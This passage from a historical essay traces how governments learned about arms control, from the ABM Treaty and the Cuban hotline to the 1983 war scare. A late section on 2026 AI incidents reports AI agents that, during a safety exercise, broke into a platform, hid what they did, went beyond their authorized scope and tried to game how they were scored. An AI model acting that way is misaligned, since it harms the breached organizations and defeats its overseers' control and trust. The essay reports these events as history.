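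The Americans were also free to disagree with their own government. Doty promised to distinguish his group's views from those of the administration and of the American public. Wiesner and Ruina said they had also advised Washington against ABM, and Wiesner had attacked the deployment decision in *Look* magazine. This gave the Soviets some reason to think the scientists' argument was sincere. Doty also handed out copies of McNamara's San Francisco speech so the Soviets could compare the group's views with McNamara's.

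The two sides disagreed about trust. Blagonravov thought the lack of it was the main obstacle to an agreement, and Millionshchikov brought up Vietnam and American restrictions on trade. Wiesner thought it would be irresponsible to base military security on trust alone, and wanted them to ask how an arrangement would work without any. The argument about ABM suited this approach because each side could do the calculations for itself. Soviet and American analysts would get the same answer for 200 missiles against 100 interceptors, whether or not they trusted each other.

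Continued contact also helped. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the official arms talks, but the following February, Feld (1969) asked American colleagues in *Proposals for Sochi agenda* to comment on topics for the next Pugwash conference, in the Soviet resort of Sochi. The topics included the number of missiles needed for deterrence and a freeze on both offensive and defensive missiles.

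### Where it failed

Technical standing and access to a leader were not always enough to change policy. Few scientists anywhere had better access than Sakharov, but he failed to dissuade Khrushchev from resuming nuclear tests in 1961. He passed Khrushchev a note warning that the tests would set off another round of the arms race, especially in long-range missiles and missile defense. Khrushchev put it in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner. As Sakharov recalled in The New York Review of Books, Khrushchev said over the meal that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave foreign policy to the specialists.

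Politics could also take over the agenda. The group in Moscow spent the whole second day and part of the third on Vietnam. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, explained the American position at length, and the Soviets told him to stop the bombing. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was doing something that might lead to a military confrontation. Doty pointed out that the two governments were discussing non-proliferation despite the war. The group added the question of when conditions would be right for arms talks to its list for further study.

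The channel carried little information about Soviet forces. Rathjens asked whether a new defensive line near Tallinn was meant to stop bombers or missiles, and when the Soviet missile buildup would end. He warned that without an answer the United States would probably react as if the Tallinn line could stop both. In the words of the minutes, he made an earnest plea for more information, but he got almost none. Millionshchikov said the Soviet scientists' own information was "too thin" to discuss in detail how to keep ABM limited. He may have been telling the truth, since Soviet secrecy applied to them as well.

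The worst failure concerned multiple warheads. In December 1967 the Americans told the Soviets that putting several warheads on one missile could look like preparation for a first strike and was likely to upset the balance. They made this argument to the same people, in the same room and with the same expertise as their argument about ABM. But the United States was already developing such missiles, and the 1972 agreements did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

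## From the Glassboro summit to the ABM Treaty

Kosygin understood the case against missile defense long before he was willing to act on it. British ministers made that case to him in London in February 1967, and American leaders did so in June at Glassboro, New Jersey, months before the scientists met in Moscow that December.

### What Kosygin said in London

In London, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and his foreign secretary, George Brown, asked the Soviet Union to consider a mutual halt to ABM systems "before things went too far". The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) consists of an American official's notes on the British record, so Kosygin's words passed through at least two note-takers. Foy Kohler nevertheless told the White House that the notes gave Washington its best insight yet into how Soviet leaders saw the issue.

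Kosygin said he fully understood that when one side built defenses, it encouraged the other to develop new offensive weapons. He accepted this core of the action-reaction argument four months before McNamara tried to explain it to him. He also said that ABM systems were very costly and that he did not want to develop them, though his government had not made a final decision. Many Western officials were still new to the subject. According to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), NATO's council held its first full-scale discussion of ABM systems that March.

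Kosygin rejected the conclusion that both sides should give up defenses. As he understood them, Johnson and McNamara were asking why anyone should build interceptors when offensive missiles were cheaper. He called this "obscurantism and misanthropy", a philosophy of killing people as cheaply as possible. He also predicted that governments would spend the money they saved on more offensive weapons. Wilson answered that Britain would not. Kosygin wanted a program for renouncing all nuclear weapons, and said that if every country could perfect its defenses, mankind could live in peace.

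In Levy's terms, Kosygin already had the causal belief that missile defenses provoke the other side to build more missiles, but not the diagnostic belief that the Americans were seriously offering to limit their own missiles too. A lecture on how arms races work was unlikely to convince him of that.

### Two days at Glassboro

The two governments arranged the summit in a hurry while Kosygin was in New York for a United Nations session on the Six-Day War. They announced the site at 6:35 p.m. the day before the summit began, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Johnson and Kosygin held three private meetings in the college president's house on 23 and 25 June, and the delegations had lunch together each day. Johnson's advisers expected little of substance.

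Kosygin had told Johnson three months earlier that he was prepared to discuss ABM systems, but nothing had happened since. Johnson began by asking for an assurance that talks would take place, which he hoped they could announce that day. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension.

At lunch that day, McNamara urged both countries to limit offensive and defensive weapons, according to extracts from the American memoranda that Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary, later gathered in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Kosygin answered as though McNamara had proposed limiting only defenses, and asked what mankind could hope to gain from that. He said he would agree if McNamara would consider offense and defense together. McNamara said he was proposing exactly that, and suggested that the two ambassadors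 explore it further. Kosygin then went back to a recent speech by McNamara, which he thought showed a "commercial approach" to the problem. Johnson tried to clear up the misunderstanding in the afternoon, but Kosygin said he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper.

Two days later Kosygin told Johnson that he had to present a three-year budget in Moscow and found it hard to explain to people why he could not give them more money for civilian projects. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson replied that both countries could cut their military budgets, and that he had held back the American ABM system to give talks a chance. He asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected again that the Americans wanted to discuss only defensive systems, and Johnson again denied it. Kosygin offered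 to come back with a delegation of experts but did not agree to a date, and he saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

The Americans corrected Kosygin several times in two days, so it is hard to believe that he misunderstood them. He may have preferred to reject a proposal they were not making. But the Americans had also given him some reason for suspicion. In Read's extracts, Johnson's first request on the first morning was for talks about ABM systems, and he brought up offensive weapons only after Kosygin complained.

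### How people retold it

A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes McNamara explaining missile defense to "a bemused Kosygin" at the lunch on 25 June. Read's extracts date that conversation to 23 June, and Kosygin's replies in them sound more irritated than bemused. The memorandum of the 25 June lunch lists McNamara as present but does not record him speaking.

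Johnson described the talks differently to different people. He told Eisenhower that they had been "pleasant, no vitriolic stuff", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary*. Soon afterward, in a call whose transcript the historian KC Johnson has published, he complained to his UN ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had stopped Kosygin every time he tried to agree to something. But Gromyko was in a separate meeting with Secretary of State Dean Rusk while the two leaders talked on 23 June, and the memorandum of the second lunch records no interruption by him. He may have held Kosygin back between sessions, which the American record would not show.

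The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, blamed the setting. He told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, that Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin privately, because the large audience had inhibited him. Dobrynin had found McNamara much more convincing in private. Thompson passed this on to Rusk in a letter of 4 August and noted that the lunch had ended before McNamara finished explaining missile defense (National Security Archive, 1967).

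Even the American government became unsure of what had happened. In February 1968, officials discussed what Kosygin had agreed to at Glassboro, and Read apparently compiled his extracts after that discussion. His paper contains at least one copying error. In the original memorandum, Kosygin objects to discussing "defensive systems only", but Read's version has "weapons systems only", which loses the point of the objection.

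### Why refusing made sense

Kosygin had good reasons to refuse even if he understood the offer perfectly. As in 1964, a ban on defenses alone would have preserved the American lead in missiles. It would also have ended competition in a field where Kosygin believed the Soviet Union was doing more work.

Limiting both kinds of weapon could also have hurt Moscow if the limits came too soon. Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 400 and is building 200 a year. The rival would catch up in three years if the larger force stayed the same size, but a freeze signed today would keep it 600 missiles behind. The Soviet Union was in roughly the rival's position. American officials had concluded in 1965 that the Russians had given up competing on numbers, but later saw them "spurt forward", as TIME's *The ABM* described it. Thompson assured Dobrynin that Washington was "not trying to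 freeze an advantage", so he evidently knew the offer looked that way to Moscow.

China provided another reason to keep some defenses. A system that American missiles could easily overwhelm might still stop a few Chinese ones. Thompson asked Dobrynin whether the Soviets thought Washington wanted to deny them such protection, and said both countries were in the same position. Interceptors might also save some of the people whom a treaty would leave undefended if deterrence failed.

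Kosygin's moral argument was weaker. He told the British that a country that built ABM systems but did not develop offensive weapons was concerned with defense. The Soviet Union was building both, so it did not meet his standard. He also gave no reason to think that anyone could perfect a missile defense. His prediction about money is harder to judge. The superpowers' combined total of warheads rose until 1986, but the Soviet Union accounted for the growth, and nobody has shown that savings on interceptors paid for it.

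### Washington builds a small one

On 2 August, less than six weeks after Glassboro and two days before Thompson wrote to Rusk, Johnson learned that McNamara had finished the first draft of a speech announcing an American ABM system. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, described a "thin" system designed against China that would also give Minuteman missiles significant protection from Soviet attack.

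McNamara had not won the argument at home either. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists five major budget issues on which he and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed that December, with missile defense first. The National Security Archive attributes the decision to deploy missile defenses to pressure from the Joint Chiefs and hawks in Congress, and says McNamara emphasized the Chinese threat because he did not want to speed up the arms race with the Soviet Union.

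In San Francisco that September, McNamara argued at length against a large ABM system and then announced a small one. The small system, later named Sentinel, was partly a reaction to Soviet behavior. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had listed the events forcing a decision, including faster Soviet deployment of protected missiles and the start of work on defenses around Moscow.

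TIME's *Green Light for ABM* reports that Johnson had been warning Moscow that a Soviet system would force the United States to build one. The announcement carried out that threat, though a Soviet official could also have taken it as proof that the Americans had never believed their own argument.

### From agreement to talk to a treaty

In January 1968 Rusk instructed Thompson to tell Kosygin that Johnson wanted official talks as soon as practicable. Kosygin agreed in June to discuss limiting and reducing both offensive missiles and ABM systems, and the two leaders announced the agreement on 1 July, the day the non-proliferation treaty was signed. McNamara had offered essentially the same formula, and Kosygin had demanded it, at the same lunch a year earlier. Kosygin dropped his condition about the Middle East, although the conflict there was no more settled than before. The war in Vietnam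 also continued, though peace talks had opened in Paris in May.

One American broadcast of the time, reprinted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), called the Soviet agreement sudden and credited McNamara's San Francisco speech for it. But in mid-July, CIA analysts concluded that the agreement and other changes in Soviet policy would not have very far-reaching effects on relations.

On 20 August, the day Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia, Kosygin proposed that delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September. Johnson postponed the announcement but kept trying for a summit, and by mid-November his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, judged Moscow "clearly ready to go". By then Richard Nixon had won the presidential election. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford warned that a new administration might need a year to prepare. Nixon let Moscow know he objected to holding a summit before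 he took office, and Kissinger told a Soviet official that its only purpose would be propaganda to embarrass the new administration.

Nixon then tied better relations to other issues, much as Kosygin had at Glassboro. According to the Office of the Historian, he expected Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and his administration was worried about the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. Talks began in Helsinki in November 1969, almost exactly a year after Clifford's warning.

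Nazarkin dates the breakthrough to May 1971, when the two governments agreed to concentrate on a permanent ABM treaty, work out some limits on offensive weapons alongside it, and leave a fuller agreement on offensive weapons for later. The Soviets had rejected a similar sequence in 1964 and again in 1967. It suited them better by 1971, because they had many more missiles and the United States was building an ABM system.

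The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and the other around a field of missile silos, each within a radius of 150 kilometers. It banned the development of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. It also forbade either country to give its air-defense missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, an ability the Americans had worried the Tallinn line might have. Each side would use its own satellites and other sensors to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission would handle questions about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The accompanying Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years.

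In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. By McNamara's logic, the American site was less threatening because it protected retaliatory missiles rather than a city.

The 59 months between McNamara's lunchtime talk and the treaty divide up as follows:

| Period | Months | What was happening |
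|---|---|---|
| June 1967 to June 1968 | 12 | Moscow would not set a date for talks |
| June to August 1968 | 2 | Both governments prepared to start |
| August 1968 to November 1969 | 15 | Czechoslovakia, the American election and a new administration |
| November 1969 to May 1971 | 18 | Negotiators disagreed about what to limit together |
| May 1971 to May 1972 | 12 | They worked out the treaty and the Interim Agreement |

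Persuading Moscow to talk took at most a year. Some persuasion surely continued during the negotiations, but for more than a quarter of the time between the summit and the treaty, both governments had agreed in principle to talks that they were not yet holding.

### Did either government learn?

Judging by private records, the Soviet case is unusual because the belief came before the policy. Kosygin accepted the action-reaction argument in February 1967 but did not agree to talks until June 1968, so something else must have changed in between. Some of the resistance was internal. Dobrynin told Thompson that a diplomat could hardly hold his own on this question against opponents who raised all kinds of technical arguments, and Thompson took him to mean the military. Thompson also inferred that the Soviet government had been debating the problem for some time. In Levy's sequence, Kosygin had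 completed the first stage, changing his beliefs, but still had to build agreement around a new policy.

The Soviet Union did less well on costs and forces. It gave up the prospect of a nationwide defense, but it gave up no working defense and kept the system around Moscow. The best evidence that it learned is its later conduct. The United States eventually abandoned its own ABM system, which removed the most obvious pressure on the Soviet Union to keep to the bargain. Soviet leaders still did not try to leave the treaty, and by 1991 they were making a treaty on offensive weapons depend on it. However, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a far more ambitious shield, had revived the pressure in the 1980s, which weakens this evidence.

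McNamara's private papers support the view that he believed what he told Kosygin, but the American government as a whole was never as sure. It gave up little in the ABM Treaty, since even supporters of missile defense could see that the system was in trouble. The Congressional Record shows Senator Edmund Muskie arguing in 1969 that the Soviets could offset the extra protection from Safeguard, Sentinel's successor, with a few months' production of missiles. According to the National Security Archive, lawyers in the Defense and State departments "strained to interpret" the treaty in the mid-1980s so that the Pentagon could develop space-based defenses. The United States withdrew in 2002. If learning counts only when it outlasts the people who did it, Moscow learned the American lesson more thoroughly than Washington did. A harsher explanation is that each government opposed missile defenses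 when it expected the other's to be better.

Many skeptics argue that Moscow signed the treaty because its own missile defense was poor and the United States had better radars and computers. On this view, Moscow accepted limits on its system in exchange for a halt to the American one, and Soviet leaders didn't need a new theory of deterrence to see that the deal favored them.

The political scientist Steve Weber argues that the superpowers learned interactively, each changing its ideas about arms control through its dealings with the other. He does not claim that this changed how deterrence works. He compares it to religion, where God may be constant while the way people worship changes. A Soviet leader could therefore have learned that agreed limits made his country safer without accepting everything McNamara believed about assured destruction. In an article that Adler discusses in *The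 emergence of cooperation*, Weber also argued that the superpowers had acquired a "joint custodianship" that set them apart from other states.

Weber's idea helps to fill a gap in the trading explanation. If Muskie was right, the American system was not much use against a full Soviet attack either, so it is odd that Moscow would have made any concession to stop it. The concession makes sense if Soviet planners feared that a small shield would grow, or that it could stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. But planners with those fears had accepted the reasoning behind the American case, at least as it applied to American shields. The treaty's duration also fits poorly with a purely tactical trade. Moscow accepted a five-year limit on missiles and a permanent one on defenses, although the withdrawal clause weakened the permanent commitment.

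Weber's account is also open to doubt. When two governments make concessions in turn, an observer can call almost any sequence of them interactive learning, and most of the available evidence about Soviet thinking comes from American files. Moscow most likely made a trade that in 1964 it would not have recognized as a good one.

### What the summit contributed

The summit did not persuade Kosygin, and earlier experience should have lowered expectations. At Vienna in 1961, Kennedy, who had prepared by reading the records of all previous official conversations with Khrushchev, tried to convince him that miscalculation could drag both countries into war. Khrushchev complained that the Americans wanted the Soviet Union "to sit like a schoolboy" with its hands on the desk, and said the word "miscalculation" should be stored away, according to a study of summits in the Reagan Library. Leaders seem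 to dislike being taught by their rivals, especially in front of colleagues.

The Glassboro summit made it harder for the Soviet leadership to put off talks on missile defense. Kosygin had promised talks three months earlier, but no talks had followed, and now he had to answer for the delay to the American president in person. Afterward, Dobrynin promised to raise the disagreement about offensive weapons with Kosygin when they met in late August. The summit also gave both governments a formula they could return to once Moscow was ready for talks.

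No one can say how much time this saved, but a few months is a reasonable guess. The Americans were already pressing the matter through their ambassador, and the Soviets might have agreed in 1968 anyway as their missile force grew. The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the change of American president then delayed the talks by fifteen months.

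## What frights and accidents teach leaders

The ABM Treaty came five years after the Glassboro summit, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis began in October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and lasted 13 days. It ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade the island. The United States also removed its missiles from Turkey the following year, a concession that neither government announced, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*.

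During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain by letter. The Americans took more than 12 hours to receive and translate one 3,000-word message from Khrushchev, and by then a second had arrived (Maranzani, History.com). Khrushchev's letters contradicted each other, and Miller (2020) writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Kennedy's advisers had to base some decisions on guesswork.

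On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the teletype line was working about two months later. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

The idea of a hotline predated those eight months. Miller dates the first unsuccessful proposal to 1958 at the latest. A presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved. In early 1962 both governments submitted draft disarmament treaties that included measures against accidental war, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. The full lag from first proposal to agreement was therefore about five years, and the crisis overcame objections that had blocked the idea for most of that time.

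The hotline was easy to accept because it limited no weapons, but it did not make either government believe the other. During the Six-Day War in 1967, Kosygin used it to dispute Johnson's information about a halt in the fighting and to warn him that their two countries might clash. President Carter later claimed to have used it to send a very tough message. Miller concludes that a hotline is simply another instrument that governments can use for any purpose.

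The Cuban missile crisis led to a teletype line between Washington and Moscow. It also left Soviet leaders determined not to be the weaker side again, so it probably led them to build many more missiles.

### Reagan's 1983

President Reagan's change of view in 1983 is harder to trace to a single fright, partly because a film and briefings from his own officials also alarmed him.

Soviet leaders were already uneasy that year. The United States was building more accurate missiles and planned to start deploying intermediate-range ones in Western Europe in November. In March, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. In June, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader and a former head of the KGB, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war "could happen through miscalculation", according to Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't*.

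When Andropov led the KGB, it began a project to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike, called RYAN after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Its staff listed signs to watch for, including unusually full parking lots in Washington, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections to safety. A computer would eventually weigh the reports. The KGB required its posts abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, so Moscow was likely to receive a lot of nonsense.

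On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The plane had strayed into Soviet airspace, and officials had taken it for a spy plane. On 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgment.

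On 10 October, at Camp David, Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys the city of Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called the film very effective and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November, according to the Reagan Foundation's notes to his *Diary Entry* for that date.

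From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, one of a series of annual exercises. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes new features of that year's exercise, including an airlift that had just brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence and some aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The White House knew that the Soviets were nervous. The National Security Council had decided that Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs should not take part, to make clear that this was only a rehearsal.

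Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, told his handlers that Moscow was alarmed. He later recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November that described an alert at American bases as possibly the start of preparations for a first strike. The British passed some of his reports to Washington, but did not do so systematically until he defected in 1985.

On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, "without being in any way soft on them", that nobody intended to attack them. He and Secretary of State George Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. The same entry records "a most sobering experience", a briefing on the complete American plan for responding to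 a nuclear attack, which he had requested in October 1981.

The next day, a small group of officials discussed whether Reagan should give a speech explaining his policy toward Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *158. Editorial Note*, Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff had a draft by mid-December, and Reagan delivered the speech on 16 January 1984. He complained about Soviet military spending but called for a serious and constructive dialogue, according to the summary accompanying Learning on Screen's *Ronald Reagan address on US-Soviet relations* (1984). Andropov, who had been too ill to appear in public since August, died the following month.

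### Whether Moscow expected an attack

In January 1989 Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was about to retire as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote to senior officials that American intelligence had never dealt adequately with the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. He had been the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe during the exercise. His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and drew on more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In February 1990 it reported secretly that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

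Miles, who has worked in archives across the former Warsaw Pact, thinks this is wrong. The historian Mark Kramer, on whose research Miles draws, thinks so too.

| Evidence | The advisory board's reading | Miles's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Military activity | Warsaw Pact forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and took nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would fire them | Armies often respond to a rival's big exercise, and the alert ended on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear use |
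| RYAN | Leaders' anxiety led to more reports, and the reports made them more anxious | RYAN was still a research project, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986 |
| Soviet leaders | Key leaders genuinely believed that an American drive for superiority might lead to a sudden attack | The Politburo did not discuss the exercise at its next two meetings, and Gorbachev said it never came up |

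Miles has better evidence about the Kremlin, because the board had no access to Soviet archives. East German military analysts knew the script of the exercise beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual assessment of the international situation. On 24 November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed across the border, which would be an odd decision if its members had just feared a surprise attack. No copy of the telegram has turned up. Kramer thinks that KGB agents passed on unfounded rumors about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them.

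But the KGB's archives are still mostly closed, and some of Miles's witnesses were retired generals who had little reason to admit they had panicked.

The two sides also disagree less than their publications' titles suggest. The National Security Archive (2018), which spent 12 years getting the board's report released, accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. It argues that the confrontation raised the risk of war through miscalculation, as Andropov had told Harriman. Gordievsky himself described the exercise as a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

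The disagreement matters most for judging Perroots. During the exercise he saw signs of a higher Soviet alert and decided not to recommend a matching one. The board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had given him or his fellow officers guidance on what such signs might mean. If Miles is right, a matching alert might have done no harm, though it would have given Soviet commanders a real reason to worry.

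### What Reagan learned

Reagan changed his mind about Soviet fears before he knew the details that historians now argue over. He wrote about Soviet paranoia in November, and Matlock had drafted the speech by mid-December. But Reagan seems to have learned the extent of the Soviet military measures only in June 1984, from a memorandum by CIA director William Casey. According to Jones and colleagues, he expressed surprise and called the events "really scary". His daily intelligence brief had not mentioned the Able Archer exercise, or the Soviet reaction to it, while it was going on. He may have learned of the November events in some other way, but his change of view would be just as real if Moscow had ignored the exercise.

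Reagan had other reasons to be thinking about nuclear war that autumn, including the film, the war-plan briefing and the wargames that senior officials had played in 1982 and 1983. Protesters had also been demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. Knopf found that they never got the freeze but did push the administration into arms talks earlier than it had intended. He also reports some evidence that the movement brought out Reagan's anti-nuclear leanings. If so, Reagan had those leanings before the autumn, because he had called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons in his "evil empire" speech in March.

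Reagan's change was therefore mostly diagnostic, in Levy's sense. He knew that he was not going to attack the Soviet Union, and in November he recognized that Soviet leaders might not know it. The advisory board later called it an "especially grave error" to assume that they knew. This was simple learning, because he did not give up any goal or cancel any weapon. He was also not entirely sure of his new view. Toward the end of the scare, he asked his ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their "huffing and puffing" was propaganda.

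Election politics don't explain what Reagan wrote in his diary, since he wasn't writing it for voters. They may partly explain the speech, because 1984 was an election year and a president with a warlike reputation had every reason to talk about peace.

If Miles is right, Reagan probably overestimated how frightened the Soviets were. A partly mistaken belief would then have led him to a more careful policy, which still counts as learning by Levy's definition.

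### How frights work and how they fail

A fright makes busy people attend to what they have been putting off. The hotline had made no progress for years because officials had other priorities and some disliked the idea. Without a comparable fright, governments can take a very long time to adopt the same measure. Miller finds it odd that the United States and China took nearly three decades to set up their own hotline.

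How leaders respond to a fright depends on the ideas they already have. Kennedy's officials already had a proposal, and Miller calls Thomas Schelling the father of the idea that rivals should prepare to communicate even in war. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons but also believed that American strength kept the peace, and *The Day After* fitted both views. The film depressed him in October, but in November he dismissed it as "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and wrote that his administration would say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

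Fear can also harden a leader. On 9 December, while Matlock was still working on the speech, Reagan heard a briefing on Soviet offensive power and plans for a protracted nuclear war. He wrote in his diary that he wished "some of our pacifist loud talkers" could see the information. Three weeks earlier he had worried that the Soviets were afraid of him, and he evidently saw no contradiction between the two reactions.

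An old fright can distort how people see a new danger. The Soviet commanders of 1983 had come of age during the Second World War, which for them began with a German surprise attack in 1941. Guarding against another surprise attack was central to Soviet military doctrine, and RYAN grew partly out of that memory. The precaution was reasonable, but it encouraged officers to treat activity in Washington's parking lots as a possible sign of an attack.

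Governments learn quickly from some accidents. The Politburo changed its rule on stray aircraft 12 weeks after the Korean airliner was shot down. The whole world knew that people had died, nobody could seriously dispute who had fired, and the remedy was simply to avoid shooting down another airliner.

Able Archer had none of these advantages, and most of the American government learned nothing from it for years. In December 1983 CIA analysts judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive. A formal intelligence estimate agreed the following May. When the British ambassador raised the matter, some American officials suspected that London was using it to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missile deployments. The State Department then requested a version of the estimate for NATO allies that left out every mention of Able Archer, although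 analysts had written the estimate because of Soviet behavior during the exercise.

By 1988 new information had led the agencies to change their assessment, but they put the new assessment in an annex not meant for policymakers. The board wrote that it would probably never have looked into the matter without Perroots. Its report came more than six years after the exercise, and the public could not read it for another 25 years.

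### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that those tests had been misconfigured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

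The companies reacted within weeks. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

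A company loses little from a short pause and can easily reverse it, so a pause is weak evidence of what the company believes. OpenAI gave up more in September, when it shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was still simple learning, because OpenAI changed how it trains and releases its systems but not its aim of building more capable ones. The failed tests also suggest that the company had got better at finding the problem before it knew how to fix it.

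Outsiders got an account of the Hugging Face attack far sooner than they got one of Able Archer. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack. It found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the exercise scored them. People can draw opposite lessons from that, as they did from *The Day After*. A security engineer may see a test that needed better isolation, while someone worried about loss of control may see hundreds of systems pursuing an aim that nobody gave them, and hiding it.

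Governments moved more slowly. Washington and Beijing agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, though it is unclear how much the break-ins influenced that decision. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The 1963 hotline needed no such system because the people using it already controlled the weapons they needed to discuss.

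The same event had also frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The frights of 2026 happened mainly to American companies, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American laboratories are careless. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Such an accident would be closer to the Korean airliner, with visible victims and a cause that is hard to deny. The break-ins of 2026 are closer to Able Archer, because officials who would rather not worry can still dismiss them.

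## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Officials can find out how they would handle an accident before one happens by playing through an invented crisis, where nobody gets hurt if they choose badly. During the Cold War, Americans played such games about Berlin, Vietnam, missile defense and nuclear war. American and European officials now play them about AI.

### How a game runs

The organizers of a political-military game write a scenario that leads up to a difficult decision. They divide the players into teams, usually a blue team for the United States and its allies and a red team for the opponent, and put each team in its own room. The teams decide on their moves and send them to a control group of umpires. Under "free adjudication", the umpires use their own judgment instead of fixed rules to decide what happens next. They report the results to the teams, often move the scenario forward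 in time, and ask for another move. In the debrief afterward, players explain what they were trying to do and hear how the other team interpreted their moves.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which players take official roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. It often has no opposing team, which makes it cheaper and easier to repeat.

Players in a wargame have to act on facts that they could simply listen to in a briefing. They have to decide before all the information is in, and the opponent may then make a move that nobody expected. Someone on the red team has to work out what Moscow or Hanoi would want, and may find sensible reasons for behavior that looked irrational from Washington.

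Players can also become emotionally involved. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games that two divisions of RAND designed in the early 1950s. Players in the mathematicians' version were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while players in the social scientists' version held back. The article attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged players' emotions and, it claims, affected them long afterward. A more troubling interpretation is that two groups at the same institute got opposite answers to much the same question because they designed their games differently.

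### Berlin, 1961

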